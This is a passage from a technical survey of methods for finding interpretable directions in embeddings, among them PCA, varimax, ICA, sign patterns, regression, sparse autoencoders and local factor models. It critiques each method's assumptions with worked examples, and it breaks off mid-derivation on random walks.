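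The same repetition weakens the results for sound. Almost all the forms of a dictionary word begin with the same cluster. When the classifier is tested on one form, it has usually trained on many others from the same word, so it may succeed by recognising the word rather than detecting anything about sound. With enough dimensions, it can do this even if the labels follow no pattern. If 418 points are scattered at random and each gets one of two labels at random, a flat boundary can almost always separate the labels in 250 dimensions, and almost never in 100. This comparison is rough, because the real properties have more than two classes and the forms of a word don't coincide, but it suggests that at least part of the need for 200 or more components could come from the size of the word list. Holding out all the forms of a word together would test this.

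Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, tested the principal components of 300-dimensional English GloVe embeddings one at a time. They represented each sentence by the average score of its words on a single component. A classifier then used that one number to predict either the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree or the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree.

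| Task | Chance | Average for one component | All 300 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of the tree | 12.5% | 18.4% | 37% |
| Phrases at the top of the tree | 5% | 6.7% | 68% |

Accuracy showed no trend from the first component to the last. On both tasks the best component was among the last 100, but this is weak evidence because accuracy varied little between components (a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points), and the best of 300 would fall among the last 100 a third of the time if rank had no effect. The lack of a trend is more informative, as is the gap between 6.7% and 68%, which shows that the components together contain a good deal of this information even though no single one contains much.

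Raunak and colleagues divided the principal components of three kinds of embeddings into the top, middle and bottom hundred by variance. In fastText, the top hundred hold about 75% of the variance and the bottom hundred 9%. But on one of the two grammatical tasks, the bottom hundred scored 56.8% and the top hundred 50.7%.

Variance was a better guide to a component's usefulness on nine ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, than it was for grammar. Across the three kinds of embeddings, the top hundred components by variance did at least as well as the middle hundred in 21 of 27 comparisons, and as the bottom hundred in 25 of 27. Raunak and colleagues emphasise the exceptions and call variance a weak indicator of performance. That description fits their grammar results better than their classification results, where the leading components usually did better,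 though often by a small margin.

Grammar ranks high in the Polish findings and shows no relation to rank in the English ones, but the two concern different kinds of grammar. The Polish findings concern tense and person, which Polish marks in the form of the word itself. The English findings concern the depth of a sentence's tree, which isn't a property of any single word, and averaging word vectors discards word order. Neither result supports a general rule about which components encode grammar.

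### Human dimensions of meaning in Gemma

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. The ratings usually reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looked for the same structure in three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models.

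One study used 301 words and 28 scales from a survey of 1,750 Americans. For each scale, it averaged the differences between the embeddings in ten pairs of opposites to get a feature direction. It then measured the cosine between each word's embedding and each direction. These cosines correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In a PCA of the 301-by-28 table of cosines, the first three components explained 40–55% of the variance. They would explain only 11% if the scales were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

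This table contains only the part of each embedding that the 28 chosen directions can detect, so its low number of dimensions doesn't show that Gemma's embeddings are themselves three-dimensional. The leading component is also unlikely to be a single feature of the kind the scales measure. Many of the scale directions overlap, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and the first component of overlapping features tends to be a blend of them. "Evaluation" is a reasonable name for such a blend of kindness, health and other good qualities.

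In all three Gemma models, component 1 matches evaluation and component 3 roughly matches activity. Component 2 doesn't match potency well. Its strongest scales are blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and it runs from words such as "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy".

A rotation could explain the difference. People and models might share the same three-dimensional span but have different principal axes within it, although Kozlowski and colleagues did not test this. The strongest scales on the second human component are passive–active and slow–fast, and only its extreme words, such as "sword" and "army" at one end and "lazy" and "soft" at the other, suggest potency. In Gemma, fast–slow is among the strongest scales on component 3. The human potency component may therefore be partly a mixture of Gemma's second and third components.

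If blank–colourful and bland–savoury have little weight on any of the three human components, no rotation of those components can produce vibrancy, so the human and model components must have different spans. The agreement between the three Gemma models doesn't settle whether they do, because the models belong to one family and Kozlowski and colleagues tested them on the same words.

Both analyses use the same 28 scales, so each component is a list of 28 weights, and one could easily test this by computing the principal angles between the two spans. Small angles would mean that only the choice of axes differs. Checking the gap between the second and third eigenvalues would also help. With 301 words, North's rule treats two components as a possible mixture if the smaller eigenvalue is within about 15% of the larger.

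### Singular vectors of GPT-2's weights

A model's weights contain directions that don't depend on any choice of words. In 2022, researchers applied the SVD to the weight matrices of GPT-2-medium, a 24-layer version of GPT-2. They multiplied each singular vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final embedding into scores for possible next tokens, then read the tokens with the highest scores.

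About 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were judged interpretable, while most vectors in the earliest layers had no clear theme. In one attention head in layer 22, separate vectors had lists of tokens related to writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first singular vector of a matrix usually only distinguished common tokens from rare ones.

These percentages depend on quick judgements. For the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the researchers labelled 960 vectors by hand at about three a minute. They accepted a vector if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of each matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. Lower-ranked vectors were less readable according to the human labels, but not according to GPT-3's. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and a second round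 of checking only partly corrected this.

As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to random matrices and found no themes. The themes must come from training, but this doesn't show that the individual singular vectors are special. If a head handles writing, recordings and newspapers, a random mixture of its vectors would probably also produce a list of related words. A better control would be to rotate the leading singular vectors among themselves and have people label both the original and rotated vectors without knowing which were which.

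Critics pointed out that in the researchers' plot for one attention head, nearly all the singular values appeared to be either about 10 or about 0. If these values are nearly tied, the head's singular vectors are largely arbitrary, and only their span is well defined. Another reader objected that the plot was misleading. The matrix has at most 64 nonzero singular values, and the vertical axis extended so far down to include the rest that the nonzero ones all looked alike. On closer inspection, the first few seemed much larger than the others. The researchers describe a roughly exponential decline, with a steeper drop at the start.

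Both sides may be right about different vectors, because the first few singular values can be well separated while later ones are nearly equal. Near ties matter even when we know the weights exactly. Suppose two singular values are 10.0 and 9.8, and we replace both pairs of singular vectors with equal mixtures, a rotation of 45 degrees. The matrix changes by at most 0.2 × sin 45°, or 0.14, along any direction, which is 1.4% of the larger singular value. The head would do almost the same thing with either set of vectors, so we learn little about how it works by naming the original ones.

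The dispute mostly doesn't affect the hand-labelled count, because the plot showed an attention head and the count came from feed-forward layers. Judging the feed-forward vectors would require knowing the gaps between the singular values of each feed-forward matrix.

### Days of the week on a circle

The circle of weekdays is the clearest case of a meaningful plane without meaningful axes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it in GPT-2-small with a sparse autoencoder. They grouped the autoencoder's features by direction, rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time, and applied PCA to each result. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in components 2 and 3. Component 1 was a general "intensity" that changed the radius of the circle. The months formed another circle.

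They also gave two newer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the embeddings of the weekday token, the circle occupied the first two components at many layers. It ranked higher partly because the prompts differ only in the day and the number of days. In embeddings from ordinary text, where weekdays are a small share of the tokens, the circle would probably rank much lower.

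The axes of the circle have no special meaning because evenly spaced days vary equally in every direction, as a short calculation confirms. Place seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, so that day k is at the angle 2πk/7. Its score on an axis at angle φ is cos(2πk/7 − φ). The scores average to zero, and since cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x, the variance is

½ + ½ × the average of cos(4πk/7 − 2φ)

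The seven cosines in the last term cancel for every φ, leaving a variance of ½ in every direction.

Small irregularities will then determine the axes. Suppose Saturday and Sunday appear twice as often as the other days in a collection of texts, and the model's circle stays the same. The variance is 0.53 along the line from the weekend to Wednesday and 0.43 at right angles to it. The first component separates the weekend from the middle of the week, and a researcher could easily call it a weekend component. It would disappear if the texts mentioned every day equally often.

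Engels and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on PCA's axes. They rotated each plane and estimated, at every angle, the mutual information between its two coordinates, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If some rotation brings this close to zero, the plane may just contain two independent features. For the weekdays, the lowest value was 0.95 bits, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. They also checked whether the plane could be a mixture of features that are never active together. On a score that combined the two tests, the weekdays ranked ninth out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

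Positions between the days also seem to have meaning. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral the phrase "very early on Monday", the embedding moved along the circle towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Changing a day's position on the circle also changed Mistral's and Llama's answers, which suggests that they use the plane to calculate with days. GPT-2 has a circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with about 7 expected from random guessing. A plot of a model's embeddings therefore doesn't show whether the model can answer such questions.

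## Searching for better combinations of the top components

A researcher who trusts the span of the top k components but not the individual components can keep the span and choose new axes within it. Variance can't determine these axes if eigenvalues are tied, and it is a misleading criterion if features overlap, so the researcher needs another one. Options include the shape of the score distribution, the combination of signs shared by a group of words, and labels for a property of interest.

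The search space grows quickly with the number of components. Any two axes can turn within their common plane, so k axes have k(k − 1)/2 free angles. Two components give one angle, ten give 45 and 300 give 44,850. With ten components, trying only two settings for each angle would produce about 35 trillion candidate sets of axes.

### How the shape of the scores can break a tie

Take two perpendicular features whose strengths s₁ and s₂ are independent, each with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ. An axis at angle θ to the first feature gives the score

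y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

Its variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle, so PCA has no basis for preferring one axis to another. The fourth power of y does depend on the angle. After we expand it and drop the terms that average to zero,

average of y⁴ = (3 + κ)cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + (3 + κ)sin⁴θ

For a score with variance 1, excess kurtosis is this average minus 3. Since 3 = 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)², subtracting it leaves

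excess kurtosis of y = κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The bracketed term equals 1 on the true axes and falls to ½ at 45 degrees from them. The table shows the formula's results for four kinds of feature. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

| Angle from the true axes | Gaussian | Laplace | Yes-or-no feature, true in 1% of texts | Yes-or-no feature, true in 50% of texts |
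| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0 | 3 | 95 | −2 |
| 15° | 0 | 2.6 | 83 | −1.75 |
| 28° | 0 | 2.0 | 62 | −1.3 |
| 45° | 0 | 1.5 | 47.5 | −1 |

In every column except the Gaussian one, excess kurtosis is farthest from zero along the true axes. A researcher could therefore find them by rotating the axes until the scores are as non-Gaussian as possible. This doesn't work for two independent Gaussian features of equal variance, because they form a round cloud and no statistic can separate them.

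Kurtosis can also miss some features. A feature that is true in about 21% of texts has an excess kurtosis of zero, the same as a Gaussian, even though it takes only two values. Detecting it requires another statistic, such as skewness. On the circle of weekdays, the scores are far from Gaussian, but seven evenly spaced days have an excess kurtosis of −1.5 along every axis in the plane, so kurtosis can't be used to choose between the axes. The formula assumes independent strengths, and the two coordinates of a circle are not independent.

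### Varimax and the argument over rotation

The most popular method of this kind is varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958. Its input is a table with one row per word and one column for each of the k components, with all columns scaled to the same variance. For any proposed rotation, varimax squares the new scores, computes the variance of the squares in each column and adds up the k variances. It adjusts the rotation until this sum stops rising. The sum is large if most words score near zero on each axis and a few have extreme scores.

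Rotation doesn't change the average squared score in any column of such a table, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising the total of the fourth powers, and therefore the total kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, explain the preference for extreme scores with a single point. If its two scores satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 1, then

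x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂²

which is largest when one of the scores is zero. With many points, the best axes are those that bring as many points as possible close to one axis or another.

Psychologists often rotate the weights that link each factor to the questions on a test, because each question means something by itself. A single embedding coordinate usually has no meaning by itself, so it makes more sense to rotate the words' scores on the components.

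Statisticians have objected to rotation since the 1930s because every rotation of the k axes reproduces the data equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that if the factors are Gaussian, the data don't determine where the axes should go. Textbooks have repeated this result ever since, often adding that rotated components are easier to interpret.

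Rohe and Zeng reply that the objection depends on the variables being Gaussian. James Clerk Maxwell showed that the joint distribution of independent variables is unchanged by every rotation only if the variables are Gaussian. With any other distribution, the data contain information about the axes. Rohe and Zeng prove that PCA followed by varimax recovers the true factors, apart from their order and signs, if the factors are independent and each has positive excess kurtosis. On this view, the axes are readable because varimax estimates real factors.

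A result in the preprint of the same paper, Rohe and Zeng (2020), makes the condition easier to judge. Any variable that is exactly zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has positive excess kurtosis. Many features of text are probably that rare.

Louis Thurstone, who rotated factors by hand in the 1930s and 1940s, checked for the same thing visually. He plotted every pair of rotated factors and looked for two "radial streaks" along the axes, with most points near the centre and few elsewhere. If the points filled a circle evenly, he thought no choice of axes would be convincing. For ten components, this takes 45 plots.

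Rohe and Zeng applied the method to citations among 22,688 academic journals. Plots of the principal components showed streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotated the axes to line up with them. Each rotated axis then corresponded to an academic field. With a small k the fields were broad, such as medicine or biology, while a larger k separated pure from applied mathematics.

The preprint analysed the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. It computed 50 components and discarded twelve that were dominated by a few articles. Such components can mislead any method that favours high kurtosis. If a single article accounts for all the variance on an axis, the kurtosis of that axis roughly equals the number of articles, which is far higher than the kurtosis of any real topic.

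### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) began as a way to separate mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording. It first centres the embeddings, then whitens them by dividing the scores on each principal component by their standard deviation, so that every direction has variance 1. Finally, it rotates the axes to make the scores on each one as far from Gaussian as possible. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so this rotation should undo the mixing.

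Whitening rescales the components to have equal variance, so the gaps between eigenvalues inside the span no longer affect the choice of axes. If independent features have linearly independent directions, whitening also makes those directions perpendicular, so a single rotation can match all of them.

The four-word example from the start shows both effects. The principal components have standard deviations of 3 and 1, so whitening divides the first column of scores by 3 and leaves the second unchanged.

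| Word | Whitened scores on the two components | Score on the gender axis | Score on the royalty axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (1.41, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| queen | (0, 1.41) | −1 | 1 |
| man | (0, −1.41) | 1 | −1 |
| woman | (−1.41, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The gender and royalty axes, previously 37 degrees apart, are now perpendicular, and each lies at 45 degrees to the principal components. Scores on the gender and royalty axes have an excess kurtosis of −2, compared with −1 for scores on the principal components. A version of ICA that searches for axes whose scores are far from zero in either direction would therefore find gender and royalty exactly.

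Varimax would fail here. It maximizes kurtosis, so it would keep the two mixed components, whose kurtosis is −1, instead of separating gender and royalty, whose kurtosis is −2. Gender and royalty each split the words in half, which violates Rohe and Zeng's condition. Varimax would also fail on the balanced attributes in the model by Korchinski and colleagues. A researcher who uses varimax is therefore assuming that the features are rare.

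ICA can't exactly match features with correlated strengths, because its scores are always uncorrelated. The error is often small. After whitening, two scores with a correlation of 0.1 correspond to directions 84 degrees apart, and perpendicular axes can come within 3 degrees of both. The same correlation turned a principal component by 39 degrees when the variances were nearly equal. With a correlation of 0.5, ICA's smallest possible error rises to 15 degrees.

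### ICA on word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional fastText embeddings for 50,000 words each in English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They then used translations to find correlated axes across languages. Many ICA axes had a clear counterpart in every language, including axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. PCA axes matched much less well under the same procedure. In a separate set of English embeddings, "ferrari" scored high on an axis for cars and on one for Italian things.

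To measure interpretability, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five highest-scoring words on each axis and added a random word, the intruder. Their score divides the intruder's distance from the top words by the top words' distance from one another. It was 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA.

They also tested how well matching axes could translate English words into five other languages. The table gives the share of correct first choices on two collections of fastText embeddings, the second of which was already aligned across languages.

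| Method | First collection | Second collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping fitted to translation pairs by least squares | 84.7% | 78.9% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 43.3% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 2.1% |

ICA does far better than PCA, and randomly rotating and rescaling the embeddings barely changed its accuracy. But on the first collection, its axes give less than a quarter as many correct translations as a fitted mapping. The languages evidently share much more structure than the matched axes capture, so "universal" describes the best axes better than the whole set.

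Musil and Mareček (2024) gave the intruder test to people in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. They ran ICA on 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings and tested both ends of each component, 1,024 ends in all. Annotators saw four extreme words and one intruder, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. They found the intruder 42% of the time for ICA components and 31% for the original embedding coordinates.

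That 42% understates how many ICA components are interpretable, because most of them mean something at only one end. If people always succeed at meaningful ends and guess at the rest, about 54% of the components have one clear end. The same calculation gives 27% for the original coordinates.

Musil and Mareček also gave the test to the language model GPT-3.5, which found the intruder at 467 ends for ICA, 292 for the original coordinates and 274 for PCA. But PCA's low score is weak evidence about its top components, because the test covered all 512 components equally and PCA concentrates variance in the first few.

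Some ICA components are very narrow. One contained surnames of famous people called David, and others contained basketball scores or percentages. Components can also be combined. When Musil and Mareček multiplied the scores for a "sound" component and an "animals" component, the top words fit both, including "growl", "barking" and "purr".

### How reproducible the axes are

ICA starts from a random rotation, and different starts can lead to different axes. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) ran ICA ten times on the same fastText embeddings and grouped similar axes from different runs into 300 clusters. A cluster's quality score is near 1 if the runs agree closely. Only 118 clusters scored above 0.8 for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese.

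So more than half of the axes were not reliably reproducible, even on identical data. We would expect this if many directions in the embeddings have nearly Gaussian scores, because ICA cannot reliably separate two such directions, just as PCA cannot reliably separate two with nearly equal eigenvalues. The runs used the same words and differed only in their random start. A different vocabulary could change more of the axes.

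Li and colleagues then compared 118 axes from each language. They found 47 groups of matching axes, of which 26 included all three languages. Themes included fishing, religion, film and mathematics. This supports the claim that the languages share axes, but far fewer than a full set of 300.

### Components that are not independent

ICA returns the most independent axes it can find, even if none are fully independent. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured the remaining dependence between two components by squaring both scores for each word, multiplying the squares, and averaging the products over all words. This average is 1 for independent components with variance 1.

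The measured dependence was 1.93 between the components "dishes" and "beer", 2.00 between "Greek" and "goddess", and 2.32 between "DNA" and "acid". It was 0.99 between "dishes" and a component with words such as "statesman" and "astronomer". The high values come from words that belong to both components, such as "Demeter" and "Hephaestus" for "Greek" and "goddess". Oyama and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the component most dependent on the third 69% of the time and one with low dependence 27% of the time.

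Related topics tend to occur in the same words, so the dependence is probably a fact about language rather than a fault in the algorithm. It can still affect the axes. If the average product of squares is 1 + c instead of 1, and the other cross terms still average to zero, the formula for a mixture becomes

excess kurtosis of y = κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6c cos²θ sin²θ

At 45 degrees, the mixed axes have an excess kurtosis of κ/2 + 1.5c, which is higher than the true axes' κ if c exceeds κ/3. For Laplace features with c = 0.93, the value for "dishes" and "beer", the true axes are only slightly ahead, at 3 against 2.9. Rare features are much safer, because with a κ of 95, c would have to be above 30 for the mixed axes to have the higher excess kurtosis.

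### ICA structure and benchmark scores

If ICA axes reflect something a model uses, models with clearer axes might perform better. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) looked for this link in 25 recent text-embedding models. They used data sets of paired texts, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation. For each model, they ran ICA with 32 components on both halves of the pairs and computed the average difference between the halves on each component.

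If one component accounts for most of the difference between questions and answers, or between English and French, the model represents that difference nearly linearly. Myntti and colleagues measured how concentrated the difference was in each model, then correlated the models' ranking on this measure with their ranking on the benchmark.

| Data set | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
| --- | --- |
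| Science questions and answers | 0.81 |
| Web questions and answers, German | 0.76 |
| Contradictory statements, French | 0.71 |
| Contradictory statements, English | 0.41 |
| Web questions and answers, Bulgarian | 0.29 |
| Documents and summaries | 0.18 |

The link is strong on some data sets and weak on others, and it varies between languages on the same task. A simpler measure, the overlap between the nearest neighbours of the two halves, correlated at 0.89 for science questions and 0.93 for Bulgarian, but hardly at all for contradictory statements. These correlations are across models that also differ in size and training, so they don't show that concentrating the difference on one axis improves performance. They also don't show what the other 31 components mean.

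### Reading meaning from patterns of signs

A category may be easier to recognise from several components together than from any one of them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) developed this idea from a theory of training in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They argue that a model which learns to predict the next word will arrange its embeddings according to the singular vectors of a centred matrix that records which words can follow which contexts. In a simplified version of the theory, the model learns each component after a time proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the component's singular value, so it learns the components with the largest singular values first.

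A choice of p components and a sign for each defines a category. A word belongs to the category if its scores on those components have the chosen signs, and its typicality is the sum of the absolute values of those scores. The p components have 2ᵖ sign patterns, each corresponding to one corner region, or orthant, of the space.

In an artificial data set of plants and animals, more specific categories took more components to identify. The sign on component 1 picked out animals, adding the sign on component 2 narrowed the group to mammals, and adding the sign on component 4 narrowed it to cats and tigers.

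Zhao and Thrampoulidis found the same progression in two small data sets, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. One came from machine-written children's stories and the other from Wikipedia. Single components had no clear interpretation. With five to seven components, some patterns corresponded to past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions, proper names, months or numbers. They also found readable patterns in GPT-2's word embeddings.

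Contexts also have sign patterns, which match those of the words that fit them. Contexts such as "want to" shared a pattern with infinitive verbs, and contexts ending in "was so" or "very" shared one with adjectives. This agreement suggests that the patterns reflect how words are used, but it doesn't confirm the choice of axes, because rotating the words and contexts together would preserve the agreement.

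When two components have equal eigenvalues, their axes can rotate freely in the plane they span, and the sign regions rotate with them. If the scores form a round cloud, a 28-degree rotation changes the sign pattern of 31% of the words, and a 45-degree rotation changes half of them. The 45-degree rotation particularly affects the words with the highest typicality, because they tend to lie midway between the two axes and end up on a boundary between regions.

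The wrong axes can also give the clearest sign patterns. In the hierarchy that Nava and Wyart studied, component 3 separates flowers from trees, and the tied component 4 separates birds from fish. Flowers score about zero on component 4, so noise determines their sign and splits them between two patterns. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives flowers, trees, birds and fish each their own pattern, but neither axis then represents a single contrast.

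The number of candidates is another difficulty. There are 120 ways to choose three components from ten, each with eight sign patterns, for a total of 960 candidate categories. Allowing any number of components from one to ten raises the total to 59,048. Someone who reads the top words of several hundred patterns will probably find a few that look meaningful by chance. Zhao and Thrampoulidis mostly avoided this by taking components in order from the first, which leaves 32 patterns for five components and 128 for seven.

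They also grouped words with k-means, a standard clustering method that uses only the distances between points. The clusters included past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers. Rotation doesn't change distances, so these categories don't depend on the choice of axes within the span. Clustering therefore avoids the problem of ties for anyone who wants categories but doesn't need named axes.

### Using labels to find one direction

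If the researcher already has a property in mind, labels can replace guesses about kurtosis or signs. Suppose each text has a number y, such as a rating of its sentiment. A linear regression on the component scores x₁ to xₖ fits

y ≈ a + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Because the scores are uncorrelated, each coefficient has a simple form:

βⱼ = (covariance of xⱼ and y) / λⱼ

The direction in embedding space is then w = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ. If we rotate the components within their span, the coefficients rotate with them and w stays the same, so equal eigenvalues among these components don't affect w.

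For categories, linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that separates the group averages most, relative to the spread within each group. With two groups, it gives the same direction as a regression on the labels.

A regression on the four words, with "king" and "man" labelled 1 and "queen" and "woman" labelled −1, gives coefficients of 0.24 for component 1 and −0.71 for component 2. The corresponding direction is w = (−0.33, 0.67), and its dot product with each centred embedding reproduces the word's label exactly. About 90% of the squared length of w lies along component 2, although that component has only 10% of the variance.

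Yet w is 53 degrees from the gender direction, (2, 4). It is perpendicular to the royalty direction, because the regression must ignore royalty to predict gender. Like the whitened features of Franco and colleagues, w detects a property without pointing in that property's direction. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix C recovers the gender direction in this example, as does subtracting the average female embedding from the average male one. Confusing the two directions matters most when a researcher tries to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its embeddings.

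### How many components to keep

Dividing by λⱼ makes the coefficients of low-variance components unreliable. The sampling error of βⱼ is proportional to 1/√λⱼ, so it is ten times larger for a component with a hundredth of the variance. Keeping too many components therefore makes w noisy, but if too few are kept, the property may lie outside their span.

*Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* (Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to choose k. Supervised Semantic Differential (SSD) uses regression on principal components to relate the meaning of people's texts to their psychological traits. Researchers had previously chosen k by judgement, so they could, deliberately or not, pick the value that gave the most appealing result.

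Their procedure, a "PCA sweep", fits the regression for many values of k. For each k, it collects the words nearest to both ends of the fitted direction and groups them into clusters. An interpretability score measures how coherent the clusters are and how well they align with the direction. Since this score tends to rise as the components include more variance, the procedure removes that trend. It also measures stability as

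1 − cos(angle between the directions for successive values of k)

where lower values are better. It averages both measures over neighbouring values of k, which prevents an isolated spike from winning, and selects the smallest k with the best combined score.

Plisiecki and colleagues tested the sweep on 349 short posts about AI, whose writers had completed questionnaires on two forms of narcissism. For admiration, the form marked by self-promotion and status seeking, the sweep selected 15 components, which accounted for half of the variance. The regression explained 19% of the differences in admiration, adjusted for the number of components. High scorers tended to use words about innovation and partnership, while low scorers tended to use words about deception and ridicule. For rivalry, a more hostile form, the sweep selected 23 components, and the regression found no significant relationship.

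They repeated the analysis for admiration with 120 components and found diffuse clusters that were hard to interpret. With that many components and only 349 posts, a regression would explain about a third of the variance even if the labels were random.

The sweep doesn't select for a close fit to the trait, which removes one incentive to overfit. It does select for readable clusters, so their readability is not independent evidence that the direction is real. Because the scores are uncorrelated, adding components leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged, and the stability measure depends only on how large the new coefficients are compared with the old ones. It can't show whether a different sample of posts would give the same direction. Fitting the regression to half of the posts and predicting the trait for the rest would test that.

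*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses the same sweep in a study of racial identity and hate speech. No single k will suit every property. In the Polish embeddings, ten components were enough for tense, but grammatical gender needed about 100. Varimax and ICA have no outcome to predict, and k mainly determines how fine the categories are, as with the academic journals. A cut-off at a clear gap between eigenvalues at least makes the span of the retained components stable. Rohe and Zeng found such a gap after eight components in the newspaper data and kept those eight.

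### Methods that leave the fixed span

Rotating k components gives at most k axes, and even ICA on the full d-dimensional space gives at most d. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, some features will have no axis of their own.

A sparse autoencoder removes this limit by learning to rebuild each embedding as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a fixed vector, the d's are learned directions and the f's are non-negative strengths. The number of directions m can be many times the number of dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most of the strengths at zero for any given text, and the directions need not be perpendicular.

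In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each text contains only one of them, the embeddings lie along three rays from the centre. ICA can return only two axes, but a sparse autoencoder can learn one direction for each ray.

The method assumes that few features are active at once, rather than that features are independent or perpendicular. Its results are sensitive to the settings and the random start. It also spreads a property that needs several dimensions over many learned directions with nothing to link them, so Engels and colleagues had to group the directions before they could see the weekdays arranged in a circle.

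Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, propose an alternative for such cases. They divide the space into regions and describe each region by its centre and a few local directions. Within region r, an embedding is

h = μᵣ + Wᵣz + noise

where μᵣ is the centre, the columns of Wᵣ are the local directions, or factors, and z contains independent Gaussian strengths. They fitted models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and ten factors per region to embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region covered films, with factors that separated genres. Another contained only the word "National" in different contexts.

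Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75% of a sparse autoencoder's active features had no obvious connection to the text, while both the regions and their factors were highly interpretable. They also report that moving embeddings towards a region's centre often steers the model better than using autoencoder features.

The factors have the same rotation problem as tied components. Rotating them doesn't change WᵣWᵣᵀ and, because the model assumes Gaussian strengths, doesn't change the fit either. Each region has ten factors, which leaves 45 rotation angles undetermined. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the region's subspace as the meaningful unit.

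Even so, they labelled individual factors by reading the contexts at each end. The human and language-model labellers could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. If readers find a pattern in almost every factor when the choice of factors is arbitrary, finding one is weak evidence that an axis is the right one, whichever method produced it. A researcher could try varimax or ICA on the scores within a region, since real scores may be less Gaussian than the model assumes.

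The table compares the methods. Its third column covers only the labels a method needs to find its axes or groups. Someone still has to read the words or texts to name each axis or group.

| Method | Main assumption | Labels needed | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varimax | Features are independent and rare or heavy-tailed | None | Keeps mixed axes if features are common and balanced; follows outliers |
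| ICA | Features are independent and at most one is Gaussian | None | Nearly Gaussian axes change between runs; whitening amplifies noise in low-variance components |
| Sign patterns | Each category has consistent signs on a few top components | None | Ties rotate the regions; a wide search finds patterns by chance |
| Regression or discriminant analysis | The property varies linearly within the span | One for each text or word | Fits arbitrary labels if k is large; the direction reads the property without pointing along it |
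| Sparse autoencoder | Few features are active at once | None | Results depend on settings and random start; splits features that need several dimensions |
| Local factor model | Embeddings form regions, each with a few Gaussian factors | None | Factors within a region are defined only up to rotation |

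## False findings from random data and from directions with little or no variance

All of these search methods return directions even when the embeddings contain no structure to find. Some false findings come from chance patterns in random data. Others come from directions along which the embeddings vary little or not at all, so the data place little or no constraint on the result.

### Smooth curves from a random walk

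In a random walk, each position equals the previous position plus a random step, so the walk has no goal or stages. Yet in a space with many dimensions, projecting the walk onto its principal components produces smooth curves, and the first component accounts for about 61% of the variance.

To see why, let the steps be ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₙ, so that the position at time t is

xₜ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₜ

If there are far more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another and have almost the same length, which we can set to 1. Each principal component gives one score for each time. Let u₁, …, uₙ be such a list of scores, centred on zero and scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The variance that this pattern accounts for is proportional to the squared length of

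u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ

The step ξₛ contributes to every position from time s onwards, so its total weight in this sum is Uₛ = uₛ + uₛ₊₁ + … + uₙ. Because the steps are perpendicular, the squared length is simply

U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²

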